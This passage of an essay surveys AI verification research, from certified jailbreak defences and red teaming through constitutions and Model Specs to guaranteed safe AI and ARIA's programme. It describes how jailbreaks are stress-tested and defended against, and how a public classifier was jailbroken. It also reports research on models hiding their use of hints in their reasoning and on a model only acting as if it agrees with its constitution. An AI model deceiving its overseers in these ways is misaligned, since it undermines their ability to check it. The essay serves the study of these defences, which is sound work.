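SmoothLLM, another defence from 2023, makes N copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and goes by the majority of the model's responses. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives its guarantee. If the attack fails on any one altered copy with probability α, it fails on at least half of them with probability

Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over t from N/2 to N.

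Here C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies and α = 0.7, the defence holds with a probability of about 95 per cent.

The proof obtains α by assuming that the attack always fails once at least k of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) argues that this assumption rarely holds in practice, because attacks weaken gradually as more characters change. It assumes instead that an attack with k changed characters fails with probability at least 1 − ε. If ε is 0.2, α in the example drops to 0.56 and the guarantee drops to 76 per cent.

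This is more honest, but it loses much of a proof's appeal. The paper bases its new assumption on measurements of two known attack types. One of them rewrites the request in ordinary language, which people can usually understand despite a few typos. A new attack might survive more changes than either, and then the guarantee would not apply. Uesato and colleagues had warned in 2018 against judging a defence by the attacks that happen to be available.

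Another kind of vote requires no assumption about how attacks behave. Suppose each copy of a 100-token request keeps only ten tokens, chosen at random. If an attacker has changed five tokens, about 58 per cent of the copies contain none of the changes, so the attack can affect at most 42 per cent. If the model refused more than 92 per cent of the copies of the original request, it will still refuse more than half after the attack. With ten changed tokens, only 33 per cent of the copies are unaffected, so a majority for refusal is no longer guaranteed.

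The model must then judge requests with nine tenths of the text missing. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply this kind of random deletion to Llama-3 in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, and retrain the model to cope with the gaps. They leave the fixed instructions intact and delete only from the part an attacker could have written. The success rate of gradient-based attacks fell from 84.2 to 1.2 per cent, and the model kept 94.1 per cent of its usefulness on harmless requests. These results were measured against particular attacks and are not the certified figures.

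Certified guarantees tend to cover only small changes. In *Towards the Worst-Case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025), Huanran Chen and colleagues certified one smoothing defence against changes to about two tokens on average, or added endings of about six, fewer than the 20 tokens the gibberish attack uses.

Work on such certificates continues. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) presents a defence that needs only a model's responses, so it also works for closed models. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) addresses whole conversations. It cites an older study of assume-guarantee reasoning, a way to combine proofs about a system's components. The Berkeley group had recommended this method for AI systems.

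All these methods work well on large models because they treat the model as a black box. They avoid the specification problem by leaving it to a filter or to the model's tendency to refuse. They can prove that an attack of limited size won't change a verdict, but the verdict itself may be wrong.

### Red teaming

Most developers test their language models instead. Kohli and colleagues had compared their adversarial testing to red teaming, in which people attack their own organisation's software to find its weaknesses.

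In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, automated the practice in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. One language model wrote questions, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters answered them, and a classifier flagged offensive answers. Half a million questions produced more than 18,000 offensive replies. The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train the first model to provoke such replies. Its questions then succeeded more than 40 per cent of the time, but most had become variations on what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. A search rewarded only for finding failures tends to find the same one repeatedly, and the randomness condition in control improvisation was meant to prevent this.

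The design closely resembles the failure predictor that Uesato and colleagues built in 2018, in which one learned program was used to choose tests for another. It lacked two things that had made the earlier results trustworthy. The first was a reliable way to detect failures. A simulator records whether a car has hit a wall, but here offensive answers were identified by a learned classifier, which could be wrong. The second was knowledge of normal use. The 2018 testers knew how often each racetrack would come up, so they could convert their results into a failure rate. Nobody knows how likely users are to ask each possible question, so red teaming can show that a chatbot has thousands of bad answers without showing how often its users will see one.

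*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, measures how likely a model is to misbehave on each of a modest number of prompts, then uses the riskiest ones to forecast misbehavior across a much larger number. This addresses the rare failures that worried Christiano, but the forecast depends on users' prompts resembling the sample.

### Learning what people prefer

Developers also needed something to train towards, and the approach they adopted was to learn it from people's choices. In June 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot or a video game and asked which was better. A network learned to give each clip a score r that would explain the choices:

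P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

If A scores 2 points more than B, the model predicts that people will choose A 88 per cent of the time. A second network then learns behaviour that earns high scores.

The Berkeley group had a similar idea. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, also from 2017, Sadigh, Sastry and Seshia, working with Anca Dragan, described a program that asked people which of two simulated drives they preferred. It chose each pair so that the answer would rule out as many candidate reward functions as possible.

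Training on human feedback proved very effective for language models. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

The learned score is a kind of specification, but a verifier can't use it directly. Only differences between scores affect the predictions, so adding 10 to every score would leave the predictions unchanged. The score therefore ranks answers but doesn't separate acceptable ones from unacceptable ones, as Christiano's judge was supposed to do.

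Training also exploits errors in the score. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, because the score becomes less reliable as answers become less like those that people compared. Members of DeepMind's verification team met a related problem in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, which Johannes Welbl, Uesato, Huang, Kohli and others published in 2021. They could easily improve a model's toxicity score from an automatic classifier, but the model became worse at handling text about marginalised groups or in their dialects. Human raters also often disagreed with the classifier about the sentences it still labelled toxic.

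### Specifications in ordinary language

Neither the public nor the developers can learn from scores alone what a model is supposed to do. In 2022, DeepMind trained a chatbot called Sparrow using 23 written rules, such as not making threats and not claiming to be human. Uesato and Huang co-wrote the paper. People tried to make Sparrow break particular rules and judged whether they had succeeded, and a network learned to predict those judgements. After training, people who tried to trick Sparrow into breaking a rule still succeeded 8 per cent of the time.

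Anthropic went further in December 2022 with constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a list of written principles. A model also makes many of the comparisons between answers that people would otherwise make. The list Anthropic published for its chatbot Claude in 2023 borrowed from Sparrow's rules and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. OpenAI followed in May 2024 with the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave and whose instructions they should follow.

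The table compares such documents with the specifications that verifiers use.

| | Formal specification | Model Spec or constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Fixed by a formula | Depends on interpretation |
| Who or what checks it | An algorithm | People or another model |
| Scope | A few properties of one system | Almost any conversation |
| Evidence of compliance | A proof, or a search for violations | Results on sample conversations |

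Like the rulebooks the Berkeley group had recommended, they rank requirements in case of conflict. Under the Model Spec, OpenAI's own rules take priority over a developer's instructions, which take priority over a user's. If a company tells its chatbot to discuss only cooking, a user can't override this by asking for tax advice. Somebody still has to decide which requests an instruction covers, such as whether a question about the tax on restaurant meals counts as cooking.

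A solver can often detect a contradiction in a formal specification before anyone builds the system, but researchers have to look for contradictions in an English document by experiment. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, a 2025 paper by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, describes a large set of requests that force a model to choose between two values. The researchers gave these requests to 12 leading models and found more than 70,000 cases in which the models differed substantially. Strong disagreement often pointed to a principle that was ambiguous or contradicted another. This is a form of falsification used to find faults in the specification rather than in the system.

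These documents partly meet Achiam's call for a long written specification, though they don't give the error tolerances he wanted for each use. They also fit Byrnes's suggestion that a specification for general AI might have to describe its disposition instead of its actions. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a much longer constitution that mostly explains Anthropic's reasons and describes the character it wants Claude to have. The constitution keeps only a few absolute prohibitions, such as a ban on helping to create weapons that could kill large numbers of people.

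A document like this covers far more than Φ could, because it relies on the model to understand what its authors meant. That reliance is also its weakness, since a model that misreads its constitution, or only acts as if it agrees with it, could still pass many tests. A proof about a traffic light controller, by contrast, holds whether or not the controller understands its specification.

### What the researchers did next

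Members of DeepMind's team didn't drop verification at once. Dvijotham and Stanforth, for example, co-wrote a 2023 paper on certified training, *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*. Published papers don't show whether or when the team itself disbanded.

Kohli became head of science research at DeepMind. He was a senior author of the 2021 paper on AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins, and an author of the 2023 paper on FunSearch, in which a language model writes programs and an automatic checker keeps the best. One of FunSearch's successes was a cap set larger than any previously known. A cap set is a collection of points in a certain grid with no three in a line, and a short program can check this property completely. Kohli had considered specification harder than verification, but in mathematics precise specifications are often easy to find.

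Uesato turned to training on feedback. In 2022, he and colleagues at DeepMind compared feedback on the final answer to a school mathematics problem with feedback on each step. Both approaches produced about the same number of correct answers, but the model needed feedback on the steps, or a learned imitation of it, to make few reasoning mistakes. He later joined Anthropic, where he and Perez co-wrote *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* with colleagues in 2025. The researchers gave models hints and found that they often used the hints without mentioning them in their written reasoning. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to check a model by reading its reasoning.

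Dvijotham's work stayed closer to guarantees. In 2022 he, Nicholas Carlini and others showed that an ordinary image classifier could be certified if a separate, ready-made network first removed the random noise. This raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5 to 71 per cent, compared with 49 per cent for Cohen and colleagues. He also led work on a medical system that learns when to rely on an AI's reading of a scan and when to defer to a doctor. The system has the same structure as runtime assurance, with the doctor as the fallback.

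Four of the seven members of the 2019 team, Kohli, Gowal, Stanforth and Huang, co-wrote a 2024 paper in *Nature* on SynthID-Text, which adds a statistical watermark to a language model's output so that software can later recognise it. The watermark doesn't make the text safer, but detection has a clear measure of success.

The Berkeley researchers mostly continued to work on vehicles and robots, and used language models as tools. *ScenicNL*, a 2024 paper from Seshia's group, describes how to turn written reports of driverless car crashes into Scenic programs, so that an engineer can vary the circumstances of a real crash in simulation. The group also studied how to get language models to write code in the specialised languages that verifiers use, for which there are few examples to learn from. Sadigh moved to Stanford, where she has continued to study how robots can learn from people.

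### The four directions of 2019

Kohli and colleagues hoped that AI would help to test and verify AI. AI now helps with testing on a large scale, and automated red teaming is ordinary practice. It has helped less with verification, although language models can now write verifiers and formal proofs.

They had also called for public tools and some standardisation. DeepMind released the code for its text experiments, and verifiers for small networks now share a common format and an annual competition. For language models, the UK's AI Security Institute published a testing framework called Inspect in 2024, and in 2025 Anthropic released Petri, which uses AI agents to probe other models. But developers haven't agreed on which tests a model must pass, so results from different companies are hard to compare.

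The third direction was to move beyond small changes to images. Testers have done this, and now look for dangerous advice, leaked data and harmful actions. Certificates have changed much less. They now count changed tokens instead of measuring changes to pixels, but they still cover only inputs close to a given one.

Learning specifications was the least developed part of the 2019 statement but became the most influential. Developers now train nearly every major chatbot on people's preferences, often combined with written principles. Christiano and other alignment researchers contributed more to this success than the verification team did. Developers use the learned specification to train and test models, not to prove anything about them.

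Exact solvers and training with interval bounds, the methods most closely associated with DeepMind's agenda, didn't carry over to large language models. In lecture slides from May 2025, Kwiatkowska acknowledged that the use of certification was lagging as models became more complex. Her examples were mostly controllers and vehicles, where the methods still work. In one, a car relies on a neural network to predict from video whether a pedestrian intends to cross. Her group assumes that the pedestrian knows everything and behaves in the worst possible way, then computes a strategy for the car that minimizes the likelihood of a crash.

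Runtime assurance survived in a looser form. Many companies now run separate classifiers that monitor a chatbot's input and output and, as a safe fallback, block the answer if they detect something dangerous. Anthropic tested a prototype of such a system in 2024, and in more than 3,000 hours of attempts no one found a single jailbreak that worked on all its test questions. In February 2025 it put an updated version online for anyone to attack, and someone found such a jailbreak within days. Unlike SOTER, the classifiers came with no proof, so their developers had to learn about the remaining failures from the people who found them.

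Some verification researchers are now applying their methods to the human feedback used to train models. Kwiatkowska's slides describe a problem with training one model on the preferences of many people. A person who wants slightly more cautious answers may pretend to want extremely cautious ones to pull the average further. Her group has designed a training algorithm under which people gain little by misreporting their preferences, and has proved that its result approaches the best possible policy as the number of people and comparisons grows.

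## Which of their ideas returned in guaranteed safe AI?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave a common name to several proposals for equipping powerful AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees. Some of its 17 authors had worked on the earlier agendas. The core authors included Sanjit Seshia; Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who had written the 2015 research priorities; and Christian Szegedy, who had led the first study of adversarial examples in deep networks. Jeannette Wing and Clark Barrett were contributing authors, but nobody from DeepMind's verification team was an author.

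"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grew out of the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, where David Dalrymple, Russell, Tegmark and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio realised how similar their plans were. It names the Berkeley group's 2022 article as one of the central examples of the approach.

### The old scheme with new parts

A guaranteed safe AI system has a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system affects the world, and a *safety specification*, which states what effects are acceptable. A *verifier* provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues trace this design back to the General Problem Solver, a program published in 1961.

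| 2016 | 2024 | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Environment model E | World model | May cover human bodies or the climate, and AI may help to write it |
| Specification Φ | Safety specification | Should reflect the level of risk that society accepts |
| Verifier that answers yes or no | Verifier that gives a proof or a bound on risk | AI may find the proof |

Much of the detail in the guaranteed safe AI paper also comes from Berkeley. The paper recommends specifying whole systems, splitting a proof into obligations for each component, monitoring the world model's assumptions at run time, and keeping a backup controller. In its driverless car example, the specification is a rulebook and the world model could be written in Scenic.

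DeepMind's approach had less influence on guaranteed safe AI. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a world model, a verifier can check only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, whereas they want guarantees about outcomes.

Proponents of guaranteed safe AI want to do much more than keep a car at a safe distance. Their examples include a system that translates programs between languages, a medical adviser, and a "climate agent" that designs geoengineering projects. In 2016, Seshia and colleagues doubted that anyone could list all the relevant features of a city street, so modeling the climate and everything that depends on it looks far out of reach.

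Dalrymple and colleagues answer that an AI can be seriously dangerous only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that sufficiently accurate world models must then be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because a plan that works half the time is enough to cause a disaster. A dangerous AI could therefore use a much rougher model than a safety guarantee needs, and its model might take a form that nobody can inspect.

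### Checking the output instead of the network

In the 2016 agenda, the verifier needed a model S of the system, including any neural network inside it. Guaranteed safe AI often doesn't need this model, because the verifier can check each output before anyone acts on it.

Suppose an AI proposes tomorrow's schedule for a country's power stations. The verifier uses a model of the grid to check that no line will carry too much current under that schedule. It doesn't use the AI's weights, so the number of parameters doesn't matter. This avoids the obstacle that kept DeepMind's methods from working on large language models.

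Dalrymple and colleagues give another reason to expect this to be easier. A model of the world may be simpler than an AI that acts skilfully in it, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well.

The method suits outputs whose consequences someone can calculate, such as a schedule or a piece of software. It works less well for advice to a patient, because the verifier would need a model of what the patient will do with the advice. The method may also be too slow for a car in traffic.

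### Levels of guarantee

The paper grades world models from Level 0 to 5, specifications from 0 to 7 and verifiers from 0 to 10. Dalrymple and colleagues don't grade the earlier methods, but their definitions suggest the following levels.

| Earlier method | Scale | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Learned model that replaces a camera | World model | 1: a trained black-box simulator |
| Anthropic's constitution | Specification | 2: ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets |
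| Mobileye's rule for following another car | Specification | 3: handwritten, for a limited property |
| VerifAI's search for failures | Verifier | 4: automated tests that adapt to the system's responses |
| Sound verifier for small networks | Verifier | 9: a sound bound on the probability of failure |

The scales used by Dalrymple and colleagues make it harder to present a good test as a proof. The group considers verifiers at Level 8 or above necessary for strong guarantees. At Level 8, a tester can stop at any time and know how much of the range of possibilities remains unexplored.

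A high level on one scale can't make up for a low level on another. Even if the world model is very unlikely to be wrong at any one step, the risk of error builds up over a long plan, as it does over many hours of driving. The proof doesn't show how reliable the model is.

The top of the specification scale is a description of everything people might want in every context. Nobody knows how to write that, and the paper doesn't depend on it. The paper does require a specification that a system can satisfy completely. "Keep the risk of overload below one in a million" qualifies, unlike "Make the grid as safe as possible", because a system that reaches the target doesn't need to go further.

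### Why cheaper proof matters

Proving software correct has always taken a lot of work. Verifying the seL4 microkernel took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, according to Nora Ammann in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026). At that rate, a program of 10 million lines would take about 29,000 person-years. The real figure would probably be higher, since the effort has tended to grow faster than the code.

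Checking a proof is mechanical and takes much less work than finding one. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a checker needs only a few hundred lines of code. Engineers can therefore accept a proof from an AI they don't trust, because a sound checker will reject an invalid proof whether the AI made a mistake or tried to deceive them. If proofs took little work to produce, engineers could also re-verify a system after every change, which Seshia and colleagues had listed as one way to deal with systems that keep learning.

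The checker is also useful for training. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that a proof is harder to fake than a passed test, because the proof has to cover every case.

### What AI systems can prove

AI systems have become much better at writing proofs that a computer can check. DeepMind's AlphaProof, which writes them in a language called Lean, solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. A geometry program solved a fourth, bringing the combined score to silver-medal standard. DeepMind published the method in *Nature* in November 2025. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, so AlphaProof did not have to work out what it was supposed to prove.

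In April 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved 88.9 per cent of the problems in a standard test of mostly school-level mathematics. It solved only 49 of 658 problems from the Putnam, a university competition, but other systems overtook it within months.

For software, Ammann cites a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications. Off-the-shelf models received only the specification and had to produce a program and a proof that it was correct. They succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean. The difference may be partly because Dafny and Verus leave many routine proof steps to an automatic solver, while a Lean proof usually has to spell out more of them.

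A success rate of 27 per cent is more useful here than it would be for ordinary programming, because the checker catches every failed proof. If each attempt had an independent 27 per cent chance, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 96 per cent of the time. In practice, some tasks are too hard for a model however many times it tries. Even at a success rate of 82 per cent, a system with 100 such components would have about 18 without a proof, and a flaw in any one of them could let an attacker in.

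The tasks in a benchmark are also tidier than industrial software. In a more realistic example from early 2026, a team at the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, had a general-purpose AI rewrite the widely used compression library zlib in Lean. They proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. Galois, the software company that took part in DARPA's research, is developing a benchmark called Metron to find out when and why AI systems fail at verification on this more realistic scale.

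### What a found proof leaves unsettled

The zlib theorem illustrates the limits of easily produced proofs. It would also hold for a program that doesn't compress anything, because the original always comes back if "compress" and "decompress" both just copy the file. The theorem also doesn't cover a damaged or malicious file that the compressor never produced, which is the kind an attacker would send. An engineer who wants protection against such files has to state and prove a separate property.

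Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could also help with this by proposing specifications, criticising them, and generating cases in which two candidate specifications differ. An engineer who saw the copying program would probably add a requirement about the size of the compressed file. But somebody has to look at each case to recognise that something is wrong, and people can check only a limited number of cases.

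A checker can confirm that a power grid stays stable according to its world model, but it can't determine whether the model has the right limit for a particular cable in a heatwave. That limit depends on the physical cable, so the evidence for it would have to come from outside the proof, although AI could speed up the measurements and the modelling.

The proof checker also needs more scrutiny than before, because an AI that tries millions of proofs is more likely than a person to stumble on a bug that makes the checker accept a false one. Ammann therefore includes proof checkers in her list of software worth verifying.

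### The Safeguarded AI programme

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is testing these ideas in Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. Dalrymple designed the programme and was its first director.

The original plan had three parts. The first would build tools for writing models and specifications and for checking proofs. The second would give £18 million to a single non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning. The third would apply the results to problems such as balancing an energy grid. Together they were meant to produce a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI act only with a verified guarantee. According to the programme's revised thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, success was supposed to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only in this way.

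ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 projects that ARIA funded on the underlying theory. One belongs to Vanessa Kosoy, who had debated traps and advisors with Rohin Shah. In April 2025, nine teams, two of them led from Oxford, received money to work on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

In November 2025, Dalrymple cancelled the machine learning part of the plan shortly before applications closed. Every leading model of the previous 12 months had exceeded his expectations, and he now expected ordinary AI companies to produce many of the abilities he had planned to pay for. He had already thought it more likely than not that he would reject every applicant. The £18 million went to the tools instead.

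ARIA later dropped its second round of physical applications. It had hoped to show that a gatekeeper was a much safer way to offer powerful AI than a general chat service. ARIA had assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, but concluded from later events that this was wrong.

Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, published the revised thesis in May 2026. She thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before, so the programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. According to its call for proposals, teams work in eight-week sprints, and a separate red team attacks what they have verified. A further round offers £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, with a deadline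 of 31 October 2026, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

This kind of work has a good precedent. Between 2012 and 2017, DARPA's HACMS programme built verified flight software that expert attackers could not break, including some for a manned helicopter. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, now runs ARIA.

The new goal is easier to reach than the old one but protects against less. A verified firewall limits what an AI, or a person using one, can break into, but it doesn't stop the AI from deceiving its users or giving someone dangerous instructions. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to build verified software but says it is no substitute for work on AI safety.

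ARIA has fewer finished results so far. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, then built mathematical models of the processes they described. The public tools are still in development, and ARIA hasn't yet described a verified system in widespread use.

### Dickson's objections

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that nobody will get strong guarantees against the major threats from AI in the near term. He starts from the premise that mathematical proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world.

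His example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers used formal verification to show that its software would not fail because of certain internal flaws. The proof did not cover the landing itself, or a defective transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis programming faults account for roughly a fifth of the risk of failure. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50 to 40 per cent.

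Dickson then argues that the most serious threats are too complicated to model. He says that predicting exactly how a new virus would affect a person would require simulating the virus and the body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered a single very simple cell for 20 minutes, whereas a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. Even with a perfect model, someone would have to measure the starting conditions. Mapping a millionth of a human brain took Google researchers years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

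A commenter on the essay calls much of this a straw man. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose narrower guarantees, such as DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. A rule for such a machine could be

machine prints s ⇒ no part of s matches a sequence on the banned list.

Engineers can try to prove this about the machine's software and hardware without simulating a human body. The rule won't stop a new virus that isn't on the list, or a customer who orders harmless-looking fragments and joins them.

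The commenter has a point about that proposal, but the example Dickson criticizes is also in the paper. It is an agent that verifies whether the risk of harmful use of *any* given sequence stays below a set limit. Dickson's criticism of it seems right, and Hatfield-Dodds, who gave feedback on the paper, is even harsher, describing the biology it needs as a thousand years of progress.

Dalrymple and colleagues' best reply to the argument about symbols is that they promise guarantees only relative to a world model, which can include its own uncertainty. Every other safety method also relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so outsiders can challenge them. Their definition also allows a bound on risk instead of a proof that failure is impossible. Dickson anticipates part of this reply and says that rough estimates of failure rates would be a much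 more reasonable goal, though a much less interesting one. A sound bound is stronger than a rough estimate but weaker than a proof that failure is impossible. It can be very useful if it is low and its assumptions are well tested, but nobody can test those assumptions for a new virus.

### Which objections were new?

The earlier agendas had already faced most of Dickson's objections, often from their own writers. In its 2016 paper, the Berkeley group doubted that anyone could list the features of a street and acknowledged that existing models of human behaviour were too limited. Dickson quotes that paper to support his argument, although Seshia helped to write both it and the paper Dickson is criticising. The gap between a proof and the physical world was also familiar, and the Berkeley group had measured it on a test track.

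He finds misinformation hard to define because it can consist of true statements taken out of context. This is a new case of the specification problem that Kohli, Shah and Dougherty had discussed. He goes further than the earlier critics in his argument about measuring the starting conditions. A car needs data on the positions and speeds of nearby objects, whereas a model of a disease might need details of a patient's cells that no instrument can record.

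Dickson also expects AI, including artificial general intelligence, to be of little help in improving the models until it is too late. In 2021 Dougherty had a different worry about timing, that a specification would arrive after the products had spread. The results of 2025 and 2026 weaken the objection that proofs take too much labour to write. They don't weaken Dickson's argument about improving the models, because AlphaProof and the zlib project worked on problems that need no measurements of the world.
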